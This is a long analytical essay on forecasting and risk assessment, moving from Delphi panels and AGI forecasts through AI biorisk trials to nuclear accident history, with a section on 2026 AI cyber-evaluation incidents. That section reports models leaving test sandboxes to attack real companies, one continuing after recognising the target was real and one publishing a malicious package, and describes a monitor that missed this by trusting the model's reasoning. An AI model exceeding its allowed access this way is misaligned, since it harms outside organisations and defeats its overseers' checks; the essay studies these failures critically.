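If seven experts' errors are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is zero and the variance of the average is one seventh of a single expert's. If ρ is 0.5 because the experts have all read the same reports, the variance of the average is 57 per cent of a single expert's, and adding more experts cannot bring it below 50 per cent. Feedback between rounds can raise ρ, so a panel may look more reliable as its members become less independent.

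The harshest criticism came from inside RAND. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, compared the method with accepted standards for testing and surveys, and called it unreliable and "scientifically unvalidated". He would have kept it only as an informal aid to thinking. He and Dalkey can both be right, because Dalkey had shown that the procedure helps with facts someone can look up, while its customers mostly wanted it for questions with no known answer, such as the state of the world fifty years ahead.

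Delphi should not be blamed for Cold War threat estimates in general, though. For *The Use of the Delphi Method Within the Defense Department*, Air Force Major Eisbernd searched the unclassified literature in the 1970s and found little sign that the department used Delphi, although many others did.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology later developed a partial remedy. They add "seed" questions from the experts' own field, whose answers can be checked, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. An expert might give ten ranges, each of which she is 90 per cent sure contains the answer. If only four do, she is badly overconfident, and the analyst can discount her other estimates. The method works well for questions such as how a pollutant spreads in the air, where the seed questions closely resemble the real one. Good seed questions are much harder to write for an event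 with no precedent.

### RAND's review of AGI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues found in an April 2026 review that forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had moved earlier, whatever method the forecasters used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. On Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, the median date for AGI, under a somewhat less demanding definition, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

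These dates depend heavily on the question asked, as the bomb estimates did. When the same survey asked when all labour would be fully automated, the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for the first question. Full automation requires employers to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. That justifies some delay, but hardly 69 years if the machines are better than people at everything.

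Sarma and colleagues name several other gaps. AGI hasn't arrived, so no forecast of its date has been scored, and an analysis of 95 older predictions found those of experts "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts. Someone who is good at forecasting next year's AI test scores may not be good at forecasting AGI. Some of the most influential forecasts come from models that project growth in computing power. One person or team usually builds such a model, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results. Many of the benchmarks used to track progress stop being informative within a couple of years, because AI systems reach the top of the scale or the questions were in their training data.

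The review nevertheless argues that the shift towards earlier dates is stronger evidence because it appears across independent methods. This is its weakest step because, as it acknowledges, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. The people who answer surveys, bet on prediction markets and build the models also react to the same product releases. In 1960 the American intelligence agencies disagreed fiercely, yet all their estimates were too high. The shift in AI forecasts is real evidence, but it may come from fewer independent sources than it seems to.

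Feedback doesn't always produce agreement. The review describes a forecasting tournament on risks to human survival in which specialists and generalist forecasters argued for months and still disagreed substantially about AI. Such disagreement is more useful to a government than a forced consensus because it shows how little the available evidence settles, though Helmer might have counted it as a failure. The review recommends treating any particular predicted year as tentative and preparing for a range of futures, which seems right.

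### Biological misuse as a test case

For one AI danger, researchers have been able to check expert opinion against an experiment on whether AI gives an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that answering this question requires both a sound threat model and a robust way to test it, and found the existing studies "nascent" and often speculative.

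One of those studies was RAND's red-team exercise, published in January 2024, in which small groups of researchers played attackers and planned a biological attack. Some groups had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts judged how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two sets. That was reassuring about the models of 2023, provided that information was what a would-be attacker lacked and that carrying out the plans would have been no harder than writing them.

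Laboratory workers learn a good deal through practice that written protocols leave out. Many biologists thought this tacit knowledge was the main obstacle for novices, whatever a chatbot told them. In 2025 Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey disputed this in another RAND paper. They argued that people can put much of this knowledge into words, that language models could pass it on, and that AI companies were therefore underestimating the risk of models already on the market. Their paper gave quite a different impression of the danger from the RAND publication of a year earlier, partly because the models had improved and partly because Brent and McKelvey rejected an assumption that had made the earlier publication reassuring.

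*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. This rose to 1.5 per cent if AI acquired several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by the time the survey appeared in 2025.

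The forecast of the test score was out of date within months. The effect on the risk was less clear, because the fivefold increase rested on the assumption that a model that answers virologists' questions well can also help someone do laboratory work.

### What 153 novices managed to do

A non-profit called Active Site tested this with a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks, the necessary materials and very little instruction to attempt laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use several leading language models, some with their biological safeguards removed for the trial. Before the results were known, 77 people predicted how many participants in each group would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared these predictions with the outcome in *How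 Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, came closest, and the virologists did worst, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. But the ranking depends on the measure. The trial was designed to measure uplift. If that is the ratio between the trial's two groups, the virologists' medians imply an increase of a third and the superforecasters' a doubling, and the virologists were closer. The panels were also small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

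The trial was small too. Its percentages correspond to five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it. If each novice with AI had a 27 per cent chance of success, as the median forecaster thought, the probability of four or fewer successes would be about one in a million, so the trial refutes that forecast. If the chance was 10 per cent, a result that low would occur about 11 per cent of the time, so the trial can't exclude a modest benefit. It also tested novices using models that are well over a year old, and provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a current one.

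The result supports the biologists whom Brent and McKelvey were arguing against on tacit knowledge, at least for those models over those eight weeks. More than nine in ten participants failed, whether or not they had AI. The result also casts doubt on whether high scores in written tests show how much a model helps in practice.

### From laboratory skill to the risk of an epidemic

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. By then they knew the result and had seen one another's predictions. The question was how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

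That is a small change for people who had just learned they had overestimated the AI group's success rate about fivefold. It may be reasonable, since an outbreak also depends on whether anyone wants to cause one, and the question included laboratory accidents unrelated to chatbots. But it means that most of the risk estimate rests on judgements the trial couldn't test.

Parry's team also asked how a different result would have changed the estimate. If 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, the median risk would be 0.7 per cent. If half of all participants succeeded, it would be 1.3 per cent. A fivefold gain in demonstrated laboratory skill thus roughly doubled the estimated risk. In the earlier survey, a set of hypothetical capabilities, some of them measured by written tests, had multiplied the estimated risk by five. The comparison is loose because the two panels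 answered different questions, but it suggests that the experts in the earlier survey may have read too much into test scores.

The estimates were much closer together in the second round. In the first, the middle half had ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. Parry and colleagues take the narrower range as a sign that the added information built consensus. But the forecasters had received a laboratory result and each other's estimates at the same time, and RAND had found in experiments in the 1960s that seeing other people's estimates can narrow the range by itself. Showing half the panel only the laboratory result would have separated the two effects.

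### Forecasts that someone can score

A forecast with a date and a clear outcome can be scored. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. If AI solves one by then, the 81 per cent forecast will score 0.04 and the 30 per cent forecast 0.49. A few dozen questions like this could show who is the better forecaster, though a single one can't.

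Extrapolated trends can be checked in the same way. Sarma and colleagues report that the length of software task an AI agent could finish half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching nearly five hours in December 2025. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. At that pace, it should have reached about 16 hours a year later. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models now managed up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks were new and harder, but progress was evidently faster than the seven-month trend predicted.

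The biological forecasters also predicted that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent with 2030 models. In a group of 77, that is the difference between about five people and eight or nine, which could easily be due to chance, so a useful repeat would need a much larger group.

Estimates of the risk of an epidemic are hard to test against events. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 0.3 per cent a year and another at 1.5, and twenty years pass without an epidemic. The first estimate implies a 94 per cent chance of that and the second 74 per cent, so the result would barely favour either. Even a century without an epidemic would favour the first by only about three to one. Researchers can test the steps that lead to such an estimate, as Active Site did, far sooner than the estimate itself.

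Dalkey and Helmer could not test their experts' estimates without a nuclear war, but they could have tested the experts on past bombing. In 1945, American investigators had examined German and Japanese factories bombed by the Allies to find out how far production had fallen. If the four economists had been able to estimate those losses from the tonnage dropped, their estimates for atomic bombs would have deserved some trust.

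## Accidents with one's own weapons and one's own AI systems

By 1957 the United States had owned nuclear weapons for twelve years without an accidental nuclear explosion, and officers at SAC saw little reason to worry. Analysts at RAND had read secret files on crashes in which a bomb's conventional explosive had gone off, and were less confident. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, the sociologist Fred Iklé (1958) examined how a fault, a crash or one person's unauthorised act might set off an American nuclear weapon. He worked on the study with the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky.

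### Small risks, repeated

Madansky argued that SAC's clean record did not rule out a future accident. An officer who puts the probability of an accident at exactly zero will keep that estimate whatever the evidence. If he accepts that it might be slightly higher, each year without an accident lowers his estimate but never brings it to zero. The chance of a future accident then depends on how many opportunities there will be for one, and SAC was about to create many more by keeping loaded bombers on alert.

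If every opportunity carries the same independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one accident in *n* opportunities is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

As an invented example, suppose each flight carrying a bomb has a one in a million chance of causing an accidental nuclear explosion, and there are thirty such flights a day. That is nearly 11,000 flights a year, so the yearly risk is about 1.1 per cent. The table shows how yearly risk accumulates over longer periods.

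| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 40 years | Over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 33% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 55% |

SAC's record proved very little by this arithmetic, because even a risk of 5 per cent a year would have left a 54 per cent chance of twelve years without an explosion. *A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) points out that no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident and that no one has launched one by mistake or without authority. About eighty such years would be very unlikely if the risk had been 5 per cent a year throughout, but there would be a 45 per cent chance of them if it had been 1 per cent. The risk also varied, and was probably higher when SAC kept armed bombers in the air.

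Someone still has to decide how small a risk is acceptable. In 1957 Sandia, the laboratory that engineered American nuclear weapons, tried to set an acceptable probability for accidental explosions, building on an Army study that had compared them with the disasters the country had suffered in the previous half-century. The engineer Martin Hellman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, applied Sandia's criterion to nuclear terrorism and got a limit of 0.5 per cent a year, or 18 per cent over forty years. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman argues that the yearly probability of a full-scale nuclear war would have to be acceptably small because the consequences would be so catastrophic.

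The comparison with natural disasters also leaves out the danger of mistaking an accident for an attack. RAND considered part of this problem in *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage*, which covered the political and military consequences of a single explosion, including one that an enemy had staged to look like an American accident.

### Loaded bombers and false alarms

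RAND had calculated that SAC could save many more bombers if crews were ready to leave within minutes. Loading bombs took a long time, so RAND's 1956 report recommended storing them closer to the aircraft and keeping them on board aircraft on alert. With many older weapons, crews could keep the nuclear core separate until they needed it, so a crash before then could not cause a nuclear explosion. By the early 1960s, alert bombers carried weapons with the core sealed inside.

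Sandia's engineers were uneasy about the safety of American nuclear weapons. Their October 1961 report, published by the National Security Archive, discusses equipment malfunctions ("never assumed to be negligible"), accidental human actions and deliberate unauthorised use. They had recent accidents to consider. In January 1958 a B-47 caught fire at an American base in Morocco, and plutonium from its bomb melted into the runway. In January 1961 a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One came down by parachute with little damage, and the other broke apart on impact. Neither bomb exploded, but three of the eight crew died.

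RAND's 1956 report was more careful about the decision to go to war than about the loaded aircraft. At the time, SAC waited for the air defence command to declare an alert. Because an alert would disrupt the whole civilian economy, officers would declare one only on clear evidence. RAND expected a well-planned attack to provide no such evidence until the bombs were falling. It therefore wanted SAC to act earlier, on weaker signs, and accepted that this meant "responding to false alarms".

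RAND's solution was to require stronger evidence for more serious steps, so that officers would be less likely to take those steps by mistake. A vague warning would be enough to assemble crews, but sending bombers into the air would require a stronger one. RAND proposed weighing the evidence with statistical tests that factories used for quality control. Instead of only counting unidentified aircraft, officers would also consider where each had appeared, how high and fast it was flying, and whether it had disappeared from view.

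Under what RAND called a fail-safe procedure, bombers that took off ready for war would fly to a fixed point and turn back unless they received an order to continue. A crew that heard nothing, perhaps because its radio had failed, would therefore come home. If crews were instead told to attack unless recalled, a faulty receiver could start a war. RAND ruled out responding to ambiguous evidence by firing missiles or sending bombers that no one could recall, writing of such actions that "Their cost is the cost of World War III".

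This was a good safeguard against false alarms, but it did not protect against a mistaken order to continue or a crash on the way to the turning point. Each time SAC sent up loaded aircraft as a precaution, it risked another accident like the one at Goldsboro.

Protection reduces this conflict because a bomber in a strong shelter, or a missile in a silo, doesn't have to leave at the first warning. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had been on RAND's staff, made this argument in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* in 1960. He wanted forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights started flashing. RAND had recommended shelters and faster reactions in 1956. Both helped against a surprise attack, but only the shelters gave commanders more time to find out whether an attack was real.

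### Coded locks

Iklé's group recommended putting locks on the weapons themselves. It also wanted more use of sensors that would keep a warhead from detonating until it had gone through the conditions of a real attack, such as a missile's acceleration. By 1959 Sandia was preparing to fit such sensors to every warhead bound for Europe. Stevens, the engineer who coordinated the work, describes it in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). People called the devices "goof-proofers", and a Sandia manager was told in response that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel.

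The coded lock grew out of the work on sensors. Soldiers put an atomic demolition charge in place by hand, so it goes through no distinctive conditions that a sensor could detect. Don Wilkes of Sandia had invented a switch that could be used instead, because it closed only after receiving a particular series of electrical pulses. In 1960 his colleagues described it to Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. That December Agnew travelled with members of Congress who were worried about the custody of American weapons in allied countries, and he realised that the switch could help.

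At missile sites in Italy, an American officer held one of the keys needed for a launch. According to the National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013), Congressman Chet Holifield said in February 1961 that the Italians need only hit the officer with a blackjack "and they have got his key". In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

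Iklé's group had proposed locks about two years before Sandia briefed Agnew, but there is little evidence that the proposal led to the device. Stevens traces the device to Sandia and Los Alamos, and Bellovin (2004) gives control over allies as the original motive. Documents from the National Security Archive show that officials also feared "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One", a fear closer to Aronson's subject. RAND deserves credit for seeing the need early, but probably not for the invention.

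The armed services insisted on changing the lock's name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link", which sounded less like a restriction. Stevens explains why safety and readiness repeatedly conflicted. A safety switch should close as late as possible, once the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, but a lock should open as soon as a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. Sandia therefore kept the two devices separate. On one later bomb, carried by ageing fighters on alert in Europe, a safety device needed a signal that the aircraft could not send in flight. The Air Force chose to bypass the device on the ground, so the fighters stood on peacetime alert with one of the bomb's two main protections disabled.

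### Who could order an attack

Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND in 1959 and worked mainly on the command and control of nuclear weapons. That autumn RAND lent him to a Navy-sponsored group studying the problem in the Pacific. He concluded that people other than the president could order a nuclear attack. In an interview with the Kansas radio station KMUW (2017), he called the belief that only the president could give a valid order "always a myth". He added that nobody could call the bombers back once their crews had received an authenticated order to carry out the war plan. The fail-safe rule was meant to stop bombers from attacking without an order, so it didn't help if the wrong person gave one.

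President Eisenhower authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies when they could not reach him. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the rules, which covered a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on American forces abroad, and mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks. If the Soviet army had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower tightened the wording so that nobody would assume this authority "through accident or misinformation", and wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions.

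Delegating the authority to use nuclear weapons, like protecting the bombers, was meant to ensure that the United States could retaliate. If the Soviet Union could prevent retaliation by destroying Washington, it might be tempted to try. But each additional person with that authority might mistake a broken telephone line for an attack.

Ellsberg thought the authority had spread well below the top commanders. A 1977 newspaper report, *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, relays his account of a major at Kunsan, South Korea, who in 1960 had twelve aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and "felt he could order these planes into action". The account rests on Ellsberg's memory of one conversation and does not prove that the major had formal authority, but a mistaken belief that he had it could have been just as dangerous.

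According to UMass Amherst, which holds Ellsberg's papers, he briefed the Kennedy administration on his findings in 1961. Burr dates the first public disclosure to the early 1980s, although Ellsberg had told a news conference in 1977. The government did not release the text until 2001, and parts were still secret then. In public, officials had given a more reassuring picture. *Accidental War*, by Goldstein and Miller, quotes a 1962 press report in which SAC's commander said that only the president could start a missile countdown. But Eisenhower had authorised SAC's commander, among others, to act without the president, and Ellsberg said that Kennedy had renewed the arrangement.

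The same press report gives a better reason to trust SAC. The commander received a sign of attack but suspected a fault in the warning system and did not alert the president. His judgement kept a false alarm from going further.

### What Sagan found in the records

The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for such incidents in military records for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared two theories. In the first, organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they train people well, put safety first and provide backups. In the second, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, small failures in complicated, fast-moving systems will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan found more support for Perrow's theory in the history of American nuclear forces than he had expected.

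During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and raised the sabotage alarm. At another airfield, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots went to their nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway. The error was serious but still reversible, which was the purpose of RAND's graded steps.

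A crash in 1968 was more troubling because a precaution against false alarms could have caused one. SAC kept a bomber circling near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether it had been attacked or had only lost its communications. In January that year, a B-52 on this mission crashed near the base carrying four hydrogen bombs. If one had exploded, the United States could have lost contact with the base and the bomber at once, much as it would in a real attack.

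### Did RAND miss the danger?

RAND saw the danger of accidents but gave it less weight than surprise attack. Its 1956 report warned against final decisions on ambiguous evidence, and Iklé's group studied accidents before the worst of them happened. Ellsberg uncovered the delegation of authority while working for RAND. However, RAND's staff seem to have paid less attention to how precautions could interact, as happened at Thule.

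RAND's work gave the Air Force good arguments for readiness. Its analysts had calculated how many bombers each level of alert would save. Those calculations did not show how much each loaded bomber added to the risk of an accident, which a commander also needed to know when deciding how many to keep ready. Bruce Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, agreed with Schlosser that the wish for readily usable weapons had overridden concern for safety.

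RAND's priorities were understandable while American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet missiles. They look much worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers when the two bombs fell on North Carolina in January 1961. Overestimating an enemy can make accidents more likely, because it makes a risky alert seem worthwhile.

RAND analysts were still struggling with the problem in 1975, when Carl Builder and two colleagues studied launching missiles before Soviet warheads could destroy them. They wanted any decision to launch to depend partly on confirmed nuclear explosions in the American heartland, not just on satellite warnings. They also argued that the missiles' survival should not rest on "such an awesome commitment". Iklé, by then head of the US arms control agency, told the National Security Council that launching on warning was "accident prone".

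### AI models that left their tests

Companies test how well their AI systems can break into computers before releasing them, and in 2026 some of these tests did real damage. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and on 30 July reported six in which its model Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that this search had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

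In Anthropic's tests, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the machines online. Neither company noticed, and neither did the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report.

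The three models each behaved differently once they were outside. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

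Anthropic acknowledged that staff could have checked every route to the internet beforehand and watched the tests as they ran. The models also ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public versions, because the company wanted to measure their full abilities. Removing protections makes a test more informative but also makes any mistake more harmful, which resembles SAC's problem with loaded bombers. The resemblance is limited because a bomber has to fly, whereas a company can run such a test on a machine with no network connection.

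Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that examined a thousand runs would have a 96 per cent chance of finding none. The calculation is rough because four of the six runs came from the same exercise, but it shows why Madansky's warning about clean records also applies to AI testing.

### Anthropic changes its judgement

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew that view, called the behaviour misaligned, and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models had written about their own beliefs.

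Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with different evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic described the model's reasoning as biased, because it interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and its pursuit of the task as reckless. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned one.

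The September judgement rests on much better evidence, though it still comes from the company that built the models. METR is conducting an independent investigation. In an artificial version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour and any model that identified the exercise as a simulation was correct.

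More worryingly, Anthropic's AI monitor, reviewing the Mythos 5 incident afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The monitor failed as a backup because it relied on the same mistaken account as the model it was checking.

### Had anyone planned for this?

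The safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind already covered AI that evades or sabotages human control, and OpenAI listed such AI as a subject for research. So these companies had considered danger from their own systems, but mainly from a model working against its developer. In Anthropic's incidents, the models were doing what the company had asked, but the company didn't know they could do harm where they were working. The monitor that missed Mythos 5 was likewise meant primarily to catch catastrophic sabotage.

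Anthropic wrote in July that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk" and that it needed to change how it modelled such threats. In September it said its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Yet it had already reported milder recklessness in earlier models, and checking whether a machine is online requires no new research. Harm to outsiders from its own tests was therefore at least partly a blind spot for Anthropic. Meta's and Google's tests may have gone wrong for other reasons.

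Better isolation would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, but some tests need the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model's internet access in that test was deliberate. RAND's rule for the bombers suggests that in such tests the model should, by default, stop at a fixed point unless a person who has checked its targets tells it to continue.

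## Harms left out because nobody could measure them

SAC could count its crashes, and Anthropic could count the test runs in which Claude reached real systems. Other harms have no agreed unit, so they tend to drop out of numerical assessments without anyone deciding that they are unimportant. The analyst adds up the effects he can calculate and mentions the rest in a paragraph on uncertainty, but the official who receives the assessment uses only the total.

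Leaving a harm out of a total treats it as zero, even though often nobody believes it is zero. Suppose an analyst calculates that one effect of a bomb would kill 100,000 people, and thinks a second would kill between 20,000 and 500,000. If he leaves out the second because the range is so wide, he reports 100,000 deaths, which is below even his lowest estimate of 120,000 for the two effects combined.

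American nuclear analysts faced this problem with fire, fallout and climate, and RAND handled each of them differently.

### Why war planners counted blast and not fire

A nuclear explosion knocks buildings down with a blast wave and ignites them with heat. If enough fires start at once, they can merge into a firestorm, or mass fire, that destroys almost everything over a large area. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the Stanford historian Lynn Eden asked why American planners ignored fire damage when they calculated the damage from blast.

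Her answer was an "organisational frame", meaning an organisation's settled view of which problems it should solve and what a solution looks like. The Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing led it to study how blast destroys particular structures. By the early 1950s, its analysts could predict blast damage well by giving each target a "vulnerability number". Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, describes how testers in Nevada in 1953 made a house highly fire-resistant before destroying it, to measure the blast better. Each test improved blast predictions but added little about fire, so fire still seemed unpredictable.

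Eden's *City on Fire* (2004) describes a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. Within tens of minutes, a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles, reaching roughly 3.5 to 4.6 miles from the building. Eden thinks fire at least doubles the damage done by modern weapons, and she calls this estimate very conservative. If so, a planner who considered only blast would expect this bomb to destroy at most 20 to 32 square miles. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency put the radius of fire damage at two to five times the radius of blast damage, which would make the area four to 25 times as large.

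RAND had considered fire as early as July 1952, when Bernard Brodie, Charles Hitch and Ernst Plesset studied what hydrogen bombs would do. They expected a five-megaton bomb to cause a firestorm as far as four miles out, and thought using such weapons against cities on both sides would amount to "national suicide". Officials briefed the work as far up as President Truman.

The omission mattered most in 1960, when a joint staff under SAC's commander wrote the first combined American nuclear war plan. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told his senior officers that many firestorms were certain. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, complained to President Eisenhower that the planners had used blast as their only criterion. Thomas Gates, the Defense Secretary, suspected that relying on blast alone inflated the number of weapons the plan required, but he left office in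 January 1961. In June 1961 the planning staff concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur".

Even if that was true, it didn't justify leaving fire out. Suppose blast has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a target and fire, independently, has a 50 per cent chance. One bomb then has an 85 per cent chance of destroying it. A planner who wants at least that chance but counts only blast will assign two bombs. The plan then uses more weapons than it needs, and its estimate of deaths is too low. Ignoring fire looked cautious to an officer who wanted to be sure of destroying a target, but it wasn't cautious for a president who wanted to know what the attack would do.

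In 1983 the physicist Harold Brode and his colleague Richard Small reported that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled further research into fire damage in the early 1990s. He regarded fire as "gravy", extra damage that did not need measuring.

### Was fire really predictable?

The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005), reviewing Eden's book in *Physics Today*, objected that no reliable method of calculating mass fires existed before the 1980s. He blamed ordinary bureaucratic inertia and accused Eden of alleging a conspiracy. In her reply, Eden (2005) pointed out that she had argued against a conspiracy. Zimmerman is right that the methods were missing, but that does not explain why nobody had developed them. Brode (2005), who had spent decades refining predictions of blast, thought that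 the same effort on fire might have changed the first targeting plans. He noted that civil engineers had helped design the targeting method, but no comparable experts on fire had.

Zimmerman also argued that a skilled planner would explode the bomb higher, to spread the blast over a wider area. Brode answered that a low explosion made sense against the Pentagon, which has several floors underground.

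The dispute over the physics is harder to settle. In *Response to My Critics* (2006), Eden acknowledged that a separate group of researchers had contested Brode's claims, and that she had treated the question as closed on her own judgement. Analysts outside the Air Force had doubts too. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (hosted by Atomic Archive), called the tests of whether blast puts out fires "very contradictory". It estimated that only about 10 per cent of buildings would have a serious fire where the blast reached five pounds per square inch. The fire Eden describes around the Pentagon is about as wide as the one RAND expected in 1952 from a bomb about 17 times as powerful. Such different estimates make the planners' caution easier to understand, although a low estimate would still have been better than none.

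Eden may also be too quick to dismiss self-interest as an explanation. Burr reproduces a 1957 letter by John Morse of the Atomic Energy Commission about a Pentagon study. The study had found that smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted all the effects of an explosion. According to Morse, the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" it and destroyed every copy. If he was right, the Pentagon knew about the effects it left out, and oversight alone can't explain the omission.

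RAND described the danger of fire in 1952 and then largely set it aside. It was not the party SAC's planners overruled in 1960. Burr writes that the habit of thinking in terms of blast was strong at RAND and that RAND's work tended to reinforce it.

### How RAND estimated worldwide fallout

RAND did much better on fallout, the radioactive debris that comes down after an explosion. At the Atomic Energy Commission's request, it took on Project Sunshine, a study of how large numbers of nuclear explosions would affect people far away and years later. The chemist Willard Libby led the work in the summer of 1953. Andrew Marshall, who later criticized models that assumed a rational opponent, co-wrote RAND's *Worldwide Effects of Atomic Weapons* (1953).

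The report concentrated on strontium-90, which bombs produce in large amounts. The body stores it in bone, where it can cause cancer. RAND wanted to know how many megatons would bring the world's population up to the permissible limit of one microcurie per person. Earlier estimates, adjusted to the same limit, had ranged from 20 to 90,000 megatons, so an official could have used them to support almost any policy.

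RAND's way around this was a simple assumption. If a child grows up where the soil contains a certain ratio of strontium-90 to ordinary strontium, the child's bones will contain the same ratio. RAND could then skip most of the unknown biology between the soil and the skeleton. The calculation can be reconstructed from the report's own figures:

- Spread evenly over the earth, each megaton leaves 1 millicurie of strontium-90 per square mile.
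- An acre of soil holds 60 pounds of available ordinary strontium, so a square mile holds about 17.4 million grams.
- An adult's bones hold 0.7 grams of ordinary strontium, so they reach the limit at 1 microcurie for every 0.7 grams.
- The soil reaches that ratio at 17.4 million ÷ 0.7, or about 25 million microcuries per square mile. This equals 25,000 millicuries, or 25,000 megatons.

RAND published 25,000 megatons as a minimum, "with some trepidation". It warned that the debris would fall unevenly, in "blobs", and that the limit was an industrial standard for small numbers of workers, which might be too lax for whole populations. A farming region that received ten times its even share of debris would reach the limit after 2,500 megatons. If the proper limit was also ten times stricter, the region would reach it after 250.

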